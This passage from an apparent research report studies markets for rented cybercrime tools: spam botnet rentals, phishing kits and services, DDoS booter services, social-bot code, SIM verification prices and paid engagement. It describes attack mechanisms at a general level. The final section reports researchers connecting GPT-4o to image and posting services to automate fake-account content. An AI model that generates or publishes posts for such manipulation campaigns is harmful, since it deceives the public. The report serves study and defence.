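| Client | Addresses of hijacked machines | Messages sent | Messages per active machine per day | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,251,156 | 98 billion | 2,571 | Phishing, malware |
| 3 | 56,733 | 155 billion | 50,626 | Selling diplomas |
| 5 | 21,993 | 60 billion | 341,980 | Recruiting money mules |
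| 9 | 29,415 | 2 billion | 4,467 | Russian real estate |

(Money mules are people who pass stolen money through their own bank accounts.)

Client 5 got about 133 times as many messages out of each machine as Client 1 did. Machines from nearly all regions performed similarly. Client 1 seems to have used default address lists, possibly included free with the rental, and divided the work into such small portions that most of the machines sat idle. The most successful clients had lists of valid addresses that no other client was using.

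Client 1 therefore used a good tool badly, and may well have been an amateur. The client still sent 98 billion messages, because having a hundred times as many machines made up for the waste. Whether skill or a larger botnet had produced the spam made little difference to the people who received it. How much each client earned is unknown.

The clients also used Cutwail for different schemes. Phishing was the most common, with 16 of the rented installations, followed by malware with six. Only two advertised pharmacies. The network could deliver fake bank notices as easily as advertisements, so the people who rented it chose the targets.

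Using prices on Spamdot.biz rather than the operators' own accounts, Stone-Gross and colleagues estimate that Cutwail's operators made between $1.7 million and $4.2 million from their spam services after June 2009. The lower figure is about what 517 billion messages would bring in at the bulk price of $3.33 per million. Even the higher figure is modest for a botnet of this size, and is less than the $4.6 million that the best-paid pharmacy affiliate earned.

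### A hundred dollars of cost for each dollar earned

Spam cost other people far more than it brought in. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that it cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, roughly 100 times the revenue of about $200 million that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in worldwide.

The comparison sets costs in one country against worldwide revenue, so including other countries' costs would raise the ratio. It also uses revenue rather than profit, and profit was much smaller. The revenue estimate draws on infiltration studies, which have sampling problems, but the leaked records make it plausible. SpamIt took in $92 million in just under three years, or about $32 million a year, and it was one of dozens of pharmacy programs.

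Most of the harm fell on people who bought nothing. Customers of the pharmacies usually received what they had ordered, though McCoy and colleagues couldn't vouch for the quality of the drugs, and repeat orders brought in 27% of GlavMed's revenue and 38% of SpamIt's. Everyone else had to delete the messages or pay someone to filter them. *Click Trajectories*, by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, describes an anti-spam industry worth several billion dollars, many times what the spammers earned.

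### Free phishing kits and the people who used them

Cova, Kruegel and Vigna, in *There is No Free Phish* (2008), describe phishing kits that a user could set up by changing only the line with the email address where the fake login page sent stolen data. Some kits included detailed instructions. Kit authors sold their kits at first, and some later began giving them away.

Cova and colleagues wanted to know how these free kits worked. Over two months in 2008 they collected 503 working kits, 353 from websites that gave them away and 150 from live phishing sites. They ran each one on an isolated machine, filled in the fake login page with invented details and recorded where the kit sent them.

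Many kits secretly sent a second copy of the stolen passwords to someone else, most likely the kit's author. Of the free kits, 129 (37%) did this, as did 61 (41%) of the live ones. Kit authors could collect passwords without hosting a page or sending messages, while the users did that work and took most of the risk. Cova and colleagues conclude that the victims were both the people who typed in their passwords and the inexperienced phishers who installed the kits.

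The hidden copies of stolen passwords reduced what a kit's users could expect to earn, because its author might take the money first. They also left victims worse off, since two strangers now had their details instead of one.

Twenty of the live kits sent data to hidden addresses that also appeared in the free ones, so it seems that their users hadn't noticed. A person who could have written the kit would probably have read the code and removed the hidden address. This is some of the most direct evidence that users of a bought or borrowed abuse tool didn't understand it. One user had also apparently mistyped the address that was supposed to receive the passwords, and two of the live kits contained errors that kept them from working, which also suggests inexperience.

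But the sample over-represents such users. The researchers could obtain a live kit only if the phisher had left the installation package on the server, where anyone could download it, and careful phishers delete it. About a third of the phishing links they examined contained the imitated organization's name, which takes some planning. The researchers found no kits on those sites. Cova and colleagues consider it plausible that more experienced phishers ran them.

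Even inexperienced phishers seem to have chosen their targets. Bank of America was the most common target among the free kits, with 21 kits to PayPal's 15, but on live sites PayPal was far ahead, with 63 of the 150 kits. If users had simply installed whatever was free, the two lists should have looked more alike. Perhaps phishers preferred PayPal because stolen PayPal accounts were easier to turn into money.

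Recorded phishing continued to grow. *PhishEye* (Han, Kheir and Balzarotti, 2016) cites an industry report that put it at a record high in the second quarter of 2016. Free and cheap kits very likely contributed to the increase, and better detection may have too.

Han and colleagues also pointed out that earlier researchers had generally begun to monitor a kit only after an anti-phishing service detected it, so they missed the period when the phisher installs the kit and the first victims arrive. Han and colleagues instead ran live kits in a sandbox, an isolated environment that let them observe the whole attack while protecting the victims' data. Studies that begin only after detection can easily miss phishers who are good at avoiding it, which is another reason to be careful with estimates of how many kit users are amateurs.

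### Phishing as a service

People who use a phishing kit have to arrange their own hosting, but phishing services handle it for them, and some also help with the messages. A subscriber picks a company to imitate from a menu and receives the stolen data on a web page or in a chat channel.

LabHost, which opened in 2021, was one of the largest phishing services. It offered more than 170 fake websites for an average of $249 a month, according to Europol, the EU's police agency. In April 2024, police from 19 countries acted against it and arrested 37 people. London's Metropolitan Police counted about 2,000 paying subscribers and more than 40,000 fraudulent sites, while Europol put the number of users at 10,000. The lower number may cover only current subscribers. The users had collected 480,000 card numbers and more than a million passwords, and almost 70,000 people in the United Kingdom had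 entered their details on the fake sites.

That is an average of 240 card numbers for each of the 2,000 subscribers, or 48 for each of the 10,000 users. If success was as uneven as it was among the pharmacy affiliates, a typical user got far fewer. The operators received just under £1 million, or about £2 per stolen card number. They earned subscription fees whether or not a subscriber stole anything, much as Cutwail's operators earned rent from Client 1.

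RaccoonO365 was smaller and aimed at workplaces. It imitated Microsoft's login pages, and a subscriber could enter up to 9,000 target email addresses a day. In September 2025 Microsoft announced that it had seized 338 of the service's websites under a US court order. It said the service had been used to steal at least 5,000 passwords in 94 countries since July 2024. It had also traced at least $100,000 in payments, from which it estimated 100 to 200 subscriptions, probably an undercount. On these figures, each subscription led to roughly 25 to 50 stolen passwords. But one work password can expose a whole organization, and the targets included at least 20 American healthcare organizations.

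Both services could also capture the one-time codes that many websites now require along with a password. Building a page that does this is harder than copying a login form, and most subscribers probably couldn't have done it themselves. Subscribers also depended more on the operator than users of free kits did on the kit's author. To collect the passwords, a free kit's author had to hide an address in the code, but an operator who hosts the page sees everything victims enter and can keep a copy without hiding anything.

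We can't tell from either case what share of the subscribers were amateurs. Menus and ready-made pages suit people who can't write code, but they also save programmers time. A customer database shows who paid and what they stole. To find out whether they could have done it without the service, investigators would also need to know what the subscribers did before they joined and after the service closed.

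## Who used booter services, and what did they attack?

Booters are better documented than phishing services. Databases from at least 17 booters have leaked, researchers have bought subscriptions to attack their own servers, and some operators have answered questions about their work.

### From a web form to a flood of traffic

A customer finds a booter through a search engine, a forum or a chat channel, pays for a subscription and enters the target's address. According to *Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2015), the website then passes the order to an attack server, which the operator usually rents. The server sends small requests to badly configured machines elsewhere on the internet and forges the return address so that the replies go to the victim. *Exploring the provision of online booter services* (Hutchings and Clayton, 2016) reports that the replies are often 10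 to 20 times as large as the requests. This amplification lets one server overwhelm many victims at once.

Some booters send the traffic from hijacked devices instead. Lizard Stresser, which opened in December 2014, used hacked home routers.

The customer sees none of this and may not even know what kind of attack they have bought. *Rent to Pwn* (Karami and McCoy, 2013) showed that a booter called TwBooter advertised one kind of attack and carried out another, as *Inside Booters* (Santanna, Durban and colleagues, 2015) notes. The attack was still effective. When Karami and McCoy ordered a one-minute attack on their own server, it received 827 megabits of unwanted traffic per second, which could easily swamp a home connection. TwBooter used only 15 servers for all its customers' attacks over 52 days.

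Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) write in *Assessing the Aftermath* that booter attacks often lack the power to shut down major websites, many of which pay a protection company to filter their traffic. Booters buy the same protection because their competitors attack them.

Entry prices have stayed low. In 2014 Hutchings and Clayton compared the cheapest subscriptions at 62 booters and found a median price of $4 a month. Vu and colleagues report starting prices of a few dollars, and around $20 a month for unlimited use. More expensive plans allow longer attacks or several at once.

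Attacks typically last 5 to 10 minutes. In the databases that Santanna and colleagues studied, half lasted no more than 4 minutes and 20 seconds. But the victim could be offline for much longer, because subscribers could order as many attacks as they liked. In 58% of cases, another attack on the same target began within five minutes of the previous one.

### What the leaked databases recorded

Karami and his co-authors examined four booters in detail. They used leaked databases for three of them. The fourth, VDO (a shortened name), published its users' activity on a page of its website, and the researchers copied that page every ten minutes.

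| Booter | Period | Accounts | Subscribers | Attacks | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwBooter | 52 days, early 2013 | 312 | 277 | 48,844 | about $7,727 a month |
| Asylum Stresser | 18 months, 2011–2013 | 26,075 | 3,963 | 483,373 | $35,382 |
| Lizard Stresser | 2 weeks, 2014–2015 | 12,935 | 176 | 15,998 | $3,368 |
| VDO | 8 weeks, 2014–2015 | 11,975 | 2,779 | 138,010 | about $52,773 |

Together, the last three booters earned about $13 and carried out 92 attacks per subscriber, or about 14 cents an attack. At that price, customers have almost no reason to choose targets carefully or to stop after the first successful attack.

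The researchers checked samples of these records. Three of TwBooter's victims confirmed that the entries matched attacks on them. For VDO, the researchers compared one day of one type of attack on the public list with traces on machines the booter was abusing. All 44 victims matched.

The income figures are less certain. Karami and McCoy estimated from subscription prices that TwBooter earned $7,727 a month, but Santanna and colleagues found that the payments recorded in its database total only $8,127. Two customers account for $3,000 of that, probably because they kept retrying failed payments. Either payment records are missing or the monthly estimate is too high. If TwBooter rented its nine active servers at $250 to $300 each, it paid up to $2,700 a month for them, so whether it made much money depends on which explanation is right.

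Santanna and colleagues compared 15 leaked booter databases, including TwBooter's. In the ten with usable payment records, 1,040 of 6,306 accounts, or about one in six, had a recorded payment. More than half of these paying customers spent $5 or less. Many people therefore seem to have signed up, looked around and left, although operators sometimes deleted records, and some users without a recorded payment did launch attacks.

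Even among the people who attacked, use was very uneven. Half ordered 17 attacks or fewer, a quarter ordered more than 50, and one person ordered 2,308 in about eight days. At TwBooter, Karami and McCoy sorted most users by the length of attack that their subscription allowed:

| Group | Users | Attacks per day | Attack time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamers (up to 10 minutes) | 180 | 13 | 59 minutes |
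| Website attackers (1 to 2 hours) | 41 | 13 | 14 hours |
| Privileged users (over 2 hours) | 8 | 16 | 105 hours |

Attack time can exceed 24 hours a day because some users ran several attacks at once. If all three groups were active on the same number of days, the eight privileged users produced about half of the total attack time and the 180 gamers about a ninth. The website didn't offer ordinary customers the option these eight used, so the eight may have been friends of the operator or people who resold attacks. Counting users would make TwBooter look like a service for gamers, even though a few dedicated attackers probably accounted for much more of the attack time.

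### How skilled were the customers?

None of the databases records whether a customer could have built a botnet or an attack server, but several signs suggest that most could not. Lizard Stresser accepted only bitcoin, and fewer than 2% of its registered users bought a subscription, compared with 15% at Asylum Stresser and 23% at VDO, which took PayPal. News coverage probably also lowered Lizard Stresser's share by bringing in many curious visitors. Still, some customers seem to have had trouble paying in bitcoin. One wrote, "I don't have bitcoins," and 42 of the 225 support requests asked to pay with PayPal.

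They also did little to hide. When police seized dozens of booter websites in December 2022 and May 2023, Vu and colleagues hosted the replacement page and logged visitors' connections. Only about 2% of sessions came through a public proxy or similar service that hides the visitor's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. By comparison, people use anonymous connections for over 60% of transactions at services that disguise the origin of cryptocurrency. *Taking Down Booters*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post on the study, concludes that typical customers are young and relatively inexperienced.

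At one booter studied by Santanna and colleagues, 141 of the 599 users with surviving login records had connected from three or more IP addresses. These 141 users launched three quarters of the attacks linked to the 599. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that heavy users take precautions. Frequent logins may also partly explain the pattern, since someone who logs in more often, from home, school and a phone, will use more addresses without trying to hide.

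Some customers knew the market well. A quarter of the visitors to the seized sites tried more than one of them, and nearly 1% tried more than ten. But this doesn't mean they had the skill to build an attack themselves.

### The students who ran the booters

Between July and September 2014, Hutchings and Clayton tried to contact the operator of every booter they could find. They identified 63 websites, run by perhaps 40 to 50 people, and reached 51 of the sites. Thirteen operators replied, eleven through an online survey and two in live interviews.

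Of the ten who described themselves, nine were between 16 and 24, and eight were students. Seven rated their technical skills as advanced. Several got into the business through online games or a friend who already ran a booter.

Some booter operators had started as customers. One first ran game servers and used a booter on them, then studied how booters worked and opened one. Seeing a profit, the operator opened two more. Vu and colleagues report the same path for many operators. Buying an attack could therefore be a first step toward learning the trade, as borrowing scripts had been for novices in the 1990s, but only for a small minority of customers. Asylum Stresser alone had almost 4,000 subscribers, while Hutchings and Clayton found at most 50 operators in the whole trade.

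Operators didn't have to build their own tools either, so some of them were close to being amateurs themselves. One paid $40 for a website's code and called the result sloppy, but added that "all you really need is a nice-looking theme". Another built a site using an older booter's stolen code as a guide. A third rented attack capacity from another service at first, and later paid someone to set up servers and scripts.

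Hutchings and Clayton estimate that a typical site took in $3,700 to $5,400 a month before costs. They multiplied the median number of active accounts, 1,000, by the average price of the cheapest subscription. Two operators claimed more, one $200 to $300 a day and the other $300 to $500. The trade could apparently pay a student well, but the estimate is based on six operators' own figures, and Asylum Stresser's database shows average earnings of only about $2,000 a month.

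Selling and ordering attacks were both already illegal in the United States, Britain and Australia, but many operators believed, or said they believed, that the business was legal. Of nine who answered, five said that providing the service was not against the law where they lived, three didn't know, and one said it was illegal. Only one of ten thought it should be illegal. Eight gave network testing as their main motive, and some argued that the customer who picked the target was responsible.

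The operators' other answers make the testing explanation hard to accept. One said the customers included "kids who want to feel like they are hackers". The site tried to attract a more respectable market, but the operator said of that market, "we know where the money comes from". Operators seem to have found selling the service easier to defend than using it. On a scale from 1 (totally inappropriate) to 10 (totally appropriate), they gave an average of 7.75 to selling it to anyone who wanted it, but only 4 to 5 to using it against game servers, gamers' voice-chat servers or individuals, the targets they were asked about. The survey had thirteen volunteers, some of whom may have replied to justify themselves, so it can't show how many operators were sincere. Vu and colleagues report that many customers also wrongly think that using a booter is legal.

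### Gamers, households and schools

Before booters, the attacks that made headlines had prominent targets. One early series hit Amazon and eBay. Extortionists threatened betting websites before big sporting events, when an hour offline cost the most, and activists attacked government sites in protest.

Booters began with quarrels between gamers. The name comes from players who "booted" opponents off the internet after losing to them, as an FBI agent explained in BBC's *Push to tackle online 'booter' services*. The attacks in the databases mostly fit this origin. Karami and colleagues found that the victims of Asylum Stresser, Lizard Stresser and VDO were mostly home connections and gaming servers. When Karami and McCoy visited the 100 websites that TwBooter's customers had attacked for the longest time, the overwhelming majority were game servers or game forums.

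These attacks had no payment stage, so once a booter had removed the main technical obstacle, many customers only had to find their opponent's address. Some booters offered to look it up as an extra service.

The same service could attack any other target with an internet address. Two TwBooter customers attacked two Indian government websites and the Los Angeles police website for a combined 142 hours. Other customers attacked journalists who wrote about computer security.

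Schools became another target. Vu and colleagues cite teenagers who disrupt online exams and gamers who want an advantage as typical cases. A ten-minute attack does little harm to a shop, but it can ruin an exam for a whole class. The latest leaked database ends in early 2015, too early to show how common this is now, but schools regularly appear in official lists of victims. After seizing booter domains in April 2026, the U.S. Justice Department listed schools, government agencies, gaming platforms and critical infrastructure as targets, but gave no numbers for each.

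Large attacks continued alongside small ones. Greig reports that an attack disrupted several Norwegian government services for more than a day in August 2026, but doesn't say who was behind it. Booters added many minor attacks by people with personal grudges, and most of those victims would hardly have interested an extortionist.

### How many attacks were there?

Asylum Stresser's log alone works out at more than 300,000 attacks a year. Estimates for the whole market differ enormously, as these weekly counts from just before the December 2022 seizures show:

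| Source of the count | Attacks per week |
|---|---|
| Hopscotch (decoy machines) | about 45,000 |
| AmpPot (decoy machines) | about 80,000 |
| Netscout (a network security company) | about 400,000 |
| Booters' own websites | about 55,000,000 |

The decoys imitate the badly configured machines that booters use for amplification, so they record only amplified attacks, and only when a booter uses one of the decoys. Netscout also records other kinds, but its data leave out low-severity attacks, which probably include many that last a few minutes. All three therefore miss some attacks, and they also include some that have nothing to do with booters.

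Booters claim about 140 times as many attacks as Netscout counted. Vu and colleagues collected these claims from booter websites every Monday for two years. They argue that a sudden exaggeration would stand out, and that earlier statistical tests found patterns typical of real data. But a check for sudden jumps would miss an operator who had always multiplied the true number by ten, and a site might count every repeated order as a new attack.

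The claimed 55 million attacks a week also fits poorly with what prosecutors said about IPStresser, one of the seized sites. Krebs on Security reports that they credited it with two million registered users and 30 million attacks. If both attack counts are right, all the booters together launched nearly twice as many attacks in one week as this very large booter did over the whole period prosecutors counted. The claimed weekly total also fell by about 10 million after the seizures, and the seized sites had been getting 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day. That would mean roughly 60 attacks per visit, which is high but possible, because customers can repeat attacks and programs can order them without anyone visiting the site.

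Total attack time doesn't give a firm count of attacks either. vDOS, a leading booter of its day, sold more than 277 million seconds of attacks between April and July 2016, according to The Register (2016). On average, about 26 of its attacks were running at any moment. That makes around 170,000 attacks if they lasted 27 minutes on average, as VDO's did, but over a million if they averaged 4 minutes and 20 seconds.

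The decoys alone recorded attacks at a rate of two to four million a year, so the true total was probably at least in the millions. These records are not enough for a more exact estimate, but they are better for tracking change, since all four counts fell after the December 2022 seizures and then recovered.

### A few large booters behind many small ones

Booter websites far outnumber independent suppliers of attacks. Vu and colleagues tracked 207 booters, and two of them accounted for over half of all the attacks booters reported. That share relies on the same doubtful self-reports, so if the two leaders exaggerated more than the others, the market was less concentrated than it looks.

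Evidence from the seized sites doesn't have this weakness. Large booters let other programs order attacks automatically, and smaller booters use this to resell the larger one's capacity under their own name. These automated orders kept arriving at the seized domains, in some cases for months, apparently because nobody had noticed that the supplier was gone. Ten suppliers' domains received 97% of these automated sessions, and four of those suppliers were also among the ten largest booters. However, some orders may have come from heavy individual users rather than resellers.

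Collier, Thomas and colleagues point out in *Booting the booters* that a small booter avoids the tedious job of managing attack servers, which takes moderate technical skill, by buying from a larger one. A reseller needs only a website, a way to take payments and some customers. Musotto and Wall (2020), in *More Amazon than Mafia*, found that the business model of the booter they studied resembled legitimate online retail. Reselling makes it easy to open a new booter, but many sites can fail together when one supplier goes offline.

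The market was still large in 2026. Police from 21 countries took part in the April operation that warned 75,000 users, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). The seized databases held millions of accounts. If one in six belonged to a paying customer, as in the databases from a decade earlier, each million would represent about 170,000 customers, or fewer if people opened several accounts.

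Prices now vary widely. Greig reports that six sites charged as little as €10 before Polish police arrested their alleged operators in 2025, while NightmareStresser charged from €25 to €19,999 before US authorities seized it in September 2026. Hardly any teenagers could pay the top price to win a game, so NightmareStresser's operators presumably also wanted customers with commercial or political motives.

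Woollacott reports that attacks have become fewer but more intense, based on figures from the security company Link11, which counted 42% fewer attacks on European organizations in the first half of 2026. But that count covers organizations, and the typical booter victim in the leaked databases was a person at home or a game server.

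## Did free bot code let ordinary users run fake accounts?

Someone who wants a few hundred fake supporters on social media has more to assemble than a booter's customer, who only has to pay and name a target. *Demystifying Social Bots* (Assenmacher, Clever and colleagues, 2020) lists three technical parts of a social bot: a profile on the platform, a way for software to control it, and a program that decides what it does. The software usually controls the profile through an API, which lets outside programs read from and post to the platform. Where no API exists, the software has to operate the website or app as a person would.

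The bot also needs text to post, unless it only likes and shares other people's posts. And its account has to go undetected, because platforms remove accounts they recognize as fake. Free code could supply the program and the connection to the platform, but not the accounts, and the text it generated before modern language models was very poor.

### What programmers shared

GitHub is the largest site where programmers publish code. *Where Do Bots Come From?* (Kollanyi, 2016) searched it in April 2016 for projects that mentioned Twitter and bots, and found 4,106. Almost 100 dated from 2008 and 2009. The total reached 1,000 by 2013 and then quadrupled in about three years. GitHub opened in 2008, so some of this growth probably reflects the growth of the site.

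These figures count programs, and one program might run on thousands of accounts or on none. Most projects soon stopped receiving updates, 37% within the first day and another 20% within the first week. Other GitHub users made about one copy for every two programs, and counting those copies would raise the total to more than 6,000. People can also download code without making a public copy, so we don't know how many used it.

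Kollanyi describes a popular bot whose author returned after almost ten months to repair it because Twitter had changed how it handled requests. If an author didn't come back, users had to make such repairs themselves.

The people who published the bots were mostly not amateurs. They had an average of 29 projects each and had typically been on GitHub for two years before publishing a bot. Few seem to have intended abuse. One school in San Francisco published 37 bots written by its students. Only 41 projects, about 1%, mentioned politics in their descriptions, and most of these bots were useful or satirical, such as those that posted live election results. A few projects were openly described as spam bots.

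Kollanyi nevertheless concluded that people without advanced programming skills "could easily deploy bots on Twitter". Python, the most common language in the collection, is fairly easy to read and adapt, which supports that conclusion. But the data describe the people who wrote the code and can't show how many amateurs got it to work.

### Mostly parts, with some simple bots

*OPENBOTS* (Assenmacher, Frischlich and colleagues, 2019) extended the search to 13 social platforms and five code-sharing sites, and found 40,301 projects. *Demystifying Social Bots* counted 45,018 by June 2019. About a quarter of these were for Twitter, which suggests that shared Twitter code had more than doubled since 2016, although the searches differed. Just over half were for Telegram, a messaging app where many bots work openly as services that users can call up in a chat, so a large part of the total had nothing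 to do with fake accounts.

*OPENBOTS* selected 83 projects that stood out for long life, frequent changes or recent updates, and examined their descriptions. The largest group was 27 libraries and frameworks that help a programmer connect to a platform. Another 22 projects performed simple actions, such as posting prepared text, liking and following. Fourteen added other services, such as downloading data or handling payments. The 2020 paper selected 30 projects in a similar way, including 13 libraries and 11 simple bots that a user could run after changing a few lines.

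So most of the shared code provided parts of bots, but someone with a little technical knowledge could also find a complete simple bot. Assenmacher and colleagues inferred how much programming effort different kinds of bot would take. Bots that post prepared text, like and share took little effort, because free software already did this. A bot that also imitated a person's habits, such as by going inactive at times, took moderate skill. They considered it infeasible to build a bot that could write original posts on a topic and discuss them with other users.

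Their later search for artificial intelligence in shared bot code supports that judgment. Of 134 projects whose descriptions mentioned it or a related technique, 37 contained no code or only fragments. Sixteen generated text, mostly by following online tutorials, but the text was ungrammatical or made no sense, and the programs couldn't post it. Assenmacher and colleagues suggest that hiring people to run several fake accounts each was cheaper. They didn't compare the costs directly, but the text from these programs would have fooled few people, if any.

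They also looked at what was for sale before the 2017 German election. In a sample of English and German markets on the open web and the darknet, they found 1,102 relevant goods. About 20% advertised simple amplification, such as likes and shares, and 14% offered followers or connections. Only 2% advertised anything "intelligent", and most of these offered comments. About half served other criminal purposes, such as spreading malware.

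Platforms' decisions influenced which tools were free. The number of new Telegram projects jumped when the company opened its bot interface in June 2015, and the number of new Twitter projects fell in 2018 after Twitter made it harder for developers to register. By contrast, more paid goods were on sale for platforms where bots were harder to write. Closing an API may therefore push some users from free code to paid services. But Instagram, Facebook and YouTube are also very popular, which would attract sellers anyway.

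### What the code reveals about intent

Millimaggi and Daniel (2020), in *On Twitter Bots Behaving Badly*, read the code of 60 Twitter bots to find out whether bots are written to cause harm. They identified 28 recurring patterns, or 31 counting three ways of searching Twitter, and assessed each one's potential for abuse.

At least 11 of the 28 patterns are precautions, such as ignoring users on a blacklist or replying only to people who have contacted the bot. Others are ordinary actions that can go wrong. For example, a bot that reposts everything containing a certain keyword may spread an insult its owner has never seen. Only five of the 60 bots used a blacklist. Millimaggi and Daniel attribute this to low awareness of the problem or some degree of negligence.

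Millimaggi and Daniel then searched a larger set of 786 projects for 14 of the patterns, using their own program and reading the code themselves to find what it missed. They found that 214 projects (27%) managed their activity to stay within Twitter's usage limits, and 95 (12%) timed their pauses to resemble a person's. Twenty-two (3%) followed people and later unfollowed them, a common way of collecting followers, though the program recognized only four of these. Imitating a person's timing is the best evidence of deception here, since a bot that openly posts the weather has little reason to do it. But Millimaggi and Daniel inferred imitation from the length of the pauses, which a bot's author may have chosen for another reason.

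The code can't show what a later user wants. A function that selects people by what they write can be used to offer help to someone who is suicidal or to send a gullible person to a scam. People who write deliberately harmful bots may keep their code private, as Millimaggi and Daniel point out, so public projects probably make bot writers as a group look more innocent than they are.

### Accounts for ten cents

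A person with free bot code still needs accounts. Most platforms confirm new accounts by text message, so creating many accounts requires many phone numbers. Sellers run "farms" of thousands of SIM cards and charge for each confirmation. Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, call this market a cornerstone of the wider manipulation trade, and built an index of its daily prices for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

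The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives the average price of one verification in the year to July 2025: $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the United Kingdom, $0.26 in the United States, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. A thousand would cost about $100 in the United Kingdom and almost $5,000 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo ID. Prices also differed by platform, from about $0.10 for X and Instagram to $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

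The list price can understate the real cost, because many verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large provider's service worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If a buyer had to pay ten cents for every attempt, including failures, each successful verification would cost about 48 cents with the first provider and 11 cents with the second.

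In the month before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. Accounts on these apps display a phone number, so a foreign campaign needs local numbers to look local. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, where other users can't easily see where an account was registered. Political demand could plausibly explain the increases, though a shortage of usable numbers would also raise prices.

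Accounts with a history cost far more. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) found 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 public marketplaces between February and June 2024. The asking prices totaled more than $64 million, an average of almost $1,700 per account, but the median was $157, so a few accounts must have been very expensive. Nobody knows how many sold at these prices. The extra money buys existing followers and a profile that looks real, which take time to build.

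### Popularity as a service

Many customers pay a provider for likes, comments, views or followers, which the provider's fake accounts deliver, so the customers never handle a fake account themselves. In this report's terms, this is a service, much like a booter, and using it requires no more skill than using a booter.

*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) tested how well platforms resist paid manipulation. The researchers, who worked for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, bought engagement for 126 of their own non-political posts in the autumn of 2025. More than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 likes, comments and other reactions. On X, €10 bought 156,000 views.

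The researchers also recorded the price of a basic fake account and what happened to the accounts and engagement they had identified:

| Platform | Price of one account (euro cents) | Accounts gone after five weeks | Engagement left after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 70% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% |
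| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 68% or 83% |

(The source gives two different figures for TikTok's remaining engagement.)

Platforms removed half of the accounts on average, compared with 13% in 2024. But customers pay for the engagement, and most of it stayed up on every platform except X. VKontakte, a Russian network, deleted nearly all the accounts but left up most of their likes and comments.

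Removing accounts also costs a seller little when replacements are so cheap. Someone who keeps 1,000 basic accounts on X and loses 82% of them every five weeks would pay about €11 each time to replace the 820 lost accounts at 1.3 cents each. Losing an established account worth $157 costs more, so removal probably does more to deter people who need a credible profile than people who only want higher engagement counts on a post.

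The sellers' known income is modest. Cryptocurrency records link one provider, apparently based in Russia, to about $10,200 a month over 26 months, and another to $4,400 a month over 28 months. The smaller figure is close to what a typical booter took in. But providers can use many payment addresses, and the investigators could follow only four of their ten payments to the provider.

According to NATO StratCom COE, buyers range from individuals to companies and states. In its 2019 test, the center judged that more than 90% of purchased engagement served commercial purposes, though it based this figure on an assessment rather than a count of customers. A shop owner or musician who buys followers fits the definition of an amateur well, and there is much better evidence for this kind of customer than for beginners running bots from free code. Shared code probably helped programmers and the providers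 more than it helped ordinary users.

### How many accounts are bots?

Researchers disagree about how to count fake accounts, so it is hard to tell how free bot code affected their number. In a widely cited 2017 estimate, Varol and colleagues put bots at 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts, and platforms have reported millions of automated accounts. Assenmacher and colleagues advise caution with both kinds of figure, because later tests found that detection tools didn't reliably distinguish social bots from people, including people who run fake profiles by hand.

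One problem with counting bots is defining them, because some accounts mix posts written by a person with posts added by software. Bots also needn't deceive anyone, so an estimate of their number doesn't measure abuse. When Varol and colleagues sorted the bots they had found, one group consisted of accounts that post content from other applications.

Detector errors can also greatly distort the estimated number of bots. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, and 50,000 of them (5%) are bots. A detector correctly flags 90% of the bots but also wrongly flags 5% of the people. It therefore flags 45,000 bots and 47,500 people, which gives an estimated bot share of 9.25%, almost twice the true share. More than half of the flagged accounts belong to people.

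Now suppose the bots improve and the detector recognizes only half of them. It flags 25,000 bots and the same 47,500 people, so the reported share of bots is 7.25%. That is lower than before, although the number of bots hasn't changed, and still above the true share of 5%. Researchers can correct for such errors if they know the error rates, but they usually measure these on accounts that are already labeled. The labels may be wrong, and the bots that are easiest to label are probably also the easiest to detect.

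Researchers who buy engagement avoid part of this problem, because they know that the accounts that deliver it are for hire. The 30,000 accounts that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues identified are therefore better evidence than 30,000 accounts flagged by a detector. But this method can't measure what share of all accounts are fake, and it misses groups that run their own accounts without selling engagement.

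### When language models supplied the words

By 2025, it was easy to assemble a bot that could write its own posts, which Assenmacher and colleagues had considered infeasible in 2019. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues connected GPT-4o, a language model released in 2024, to an image generator and a commercial service that publishes posts automatically. After they wrote prompts describing the posts they wanted, the system wrote the text, made the pictures and videos, and published them on every platform in the experiment without further human work. They could generate thousands of images or hundreds of videos for €10.

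This removed the need to hire writers for simple posts, but the system still needed accounts. The researchers tried to automate account creation too and succeeded on four platforms, but Facebook and Bluesky suspended their new accounts immediately. The test doesn't show that a beginner could do the same, because people who study manipulation professionally set everything up.

Fake accounts have started to use such text. The University of Cambridge mentions a study from the year before that uncovered a network of 1,140 accounts on X using generative AI to run automated conversations. For the NATO center's experiment, the analysis firm Cyabra compared fake accounts from 2018–2023 with newer ones. The older accounts mostly posted on their own pages and boosted one another. The newer ones more often comment under posts by journalists and influencers, in several languages and in a tone that fits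 the discussion. A few well-placed comments can reach a real audience, so a campaign may need fewer accounts.

Cyabra's main example is the online discussion of the Russian drones that entered Polish airspace in September 2025. It judged 22% of 3,622 profiles, about 800, to be fake. Wrongly flagging 5% of the genuine profiles would account for fewer than 200 of these, so many were probably fake unless Cyabra's error rate was much higher. It is less certain how much of the writing AI did, because people can also write short comments that suit the conversation.

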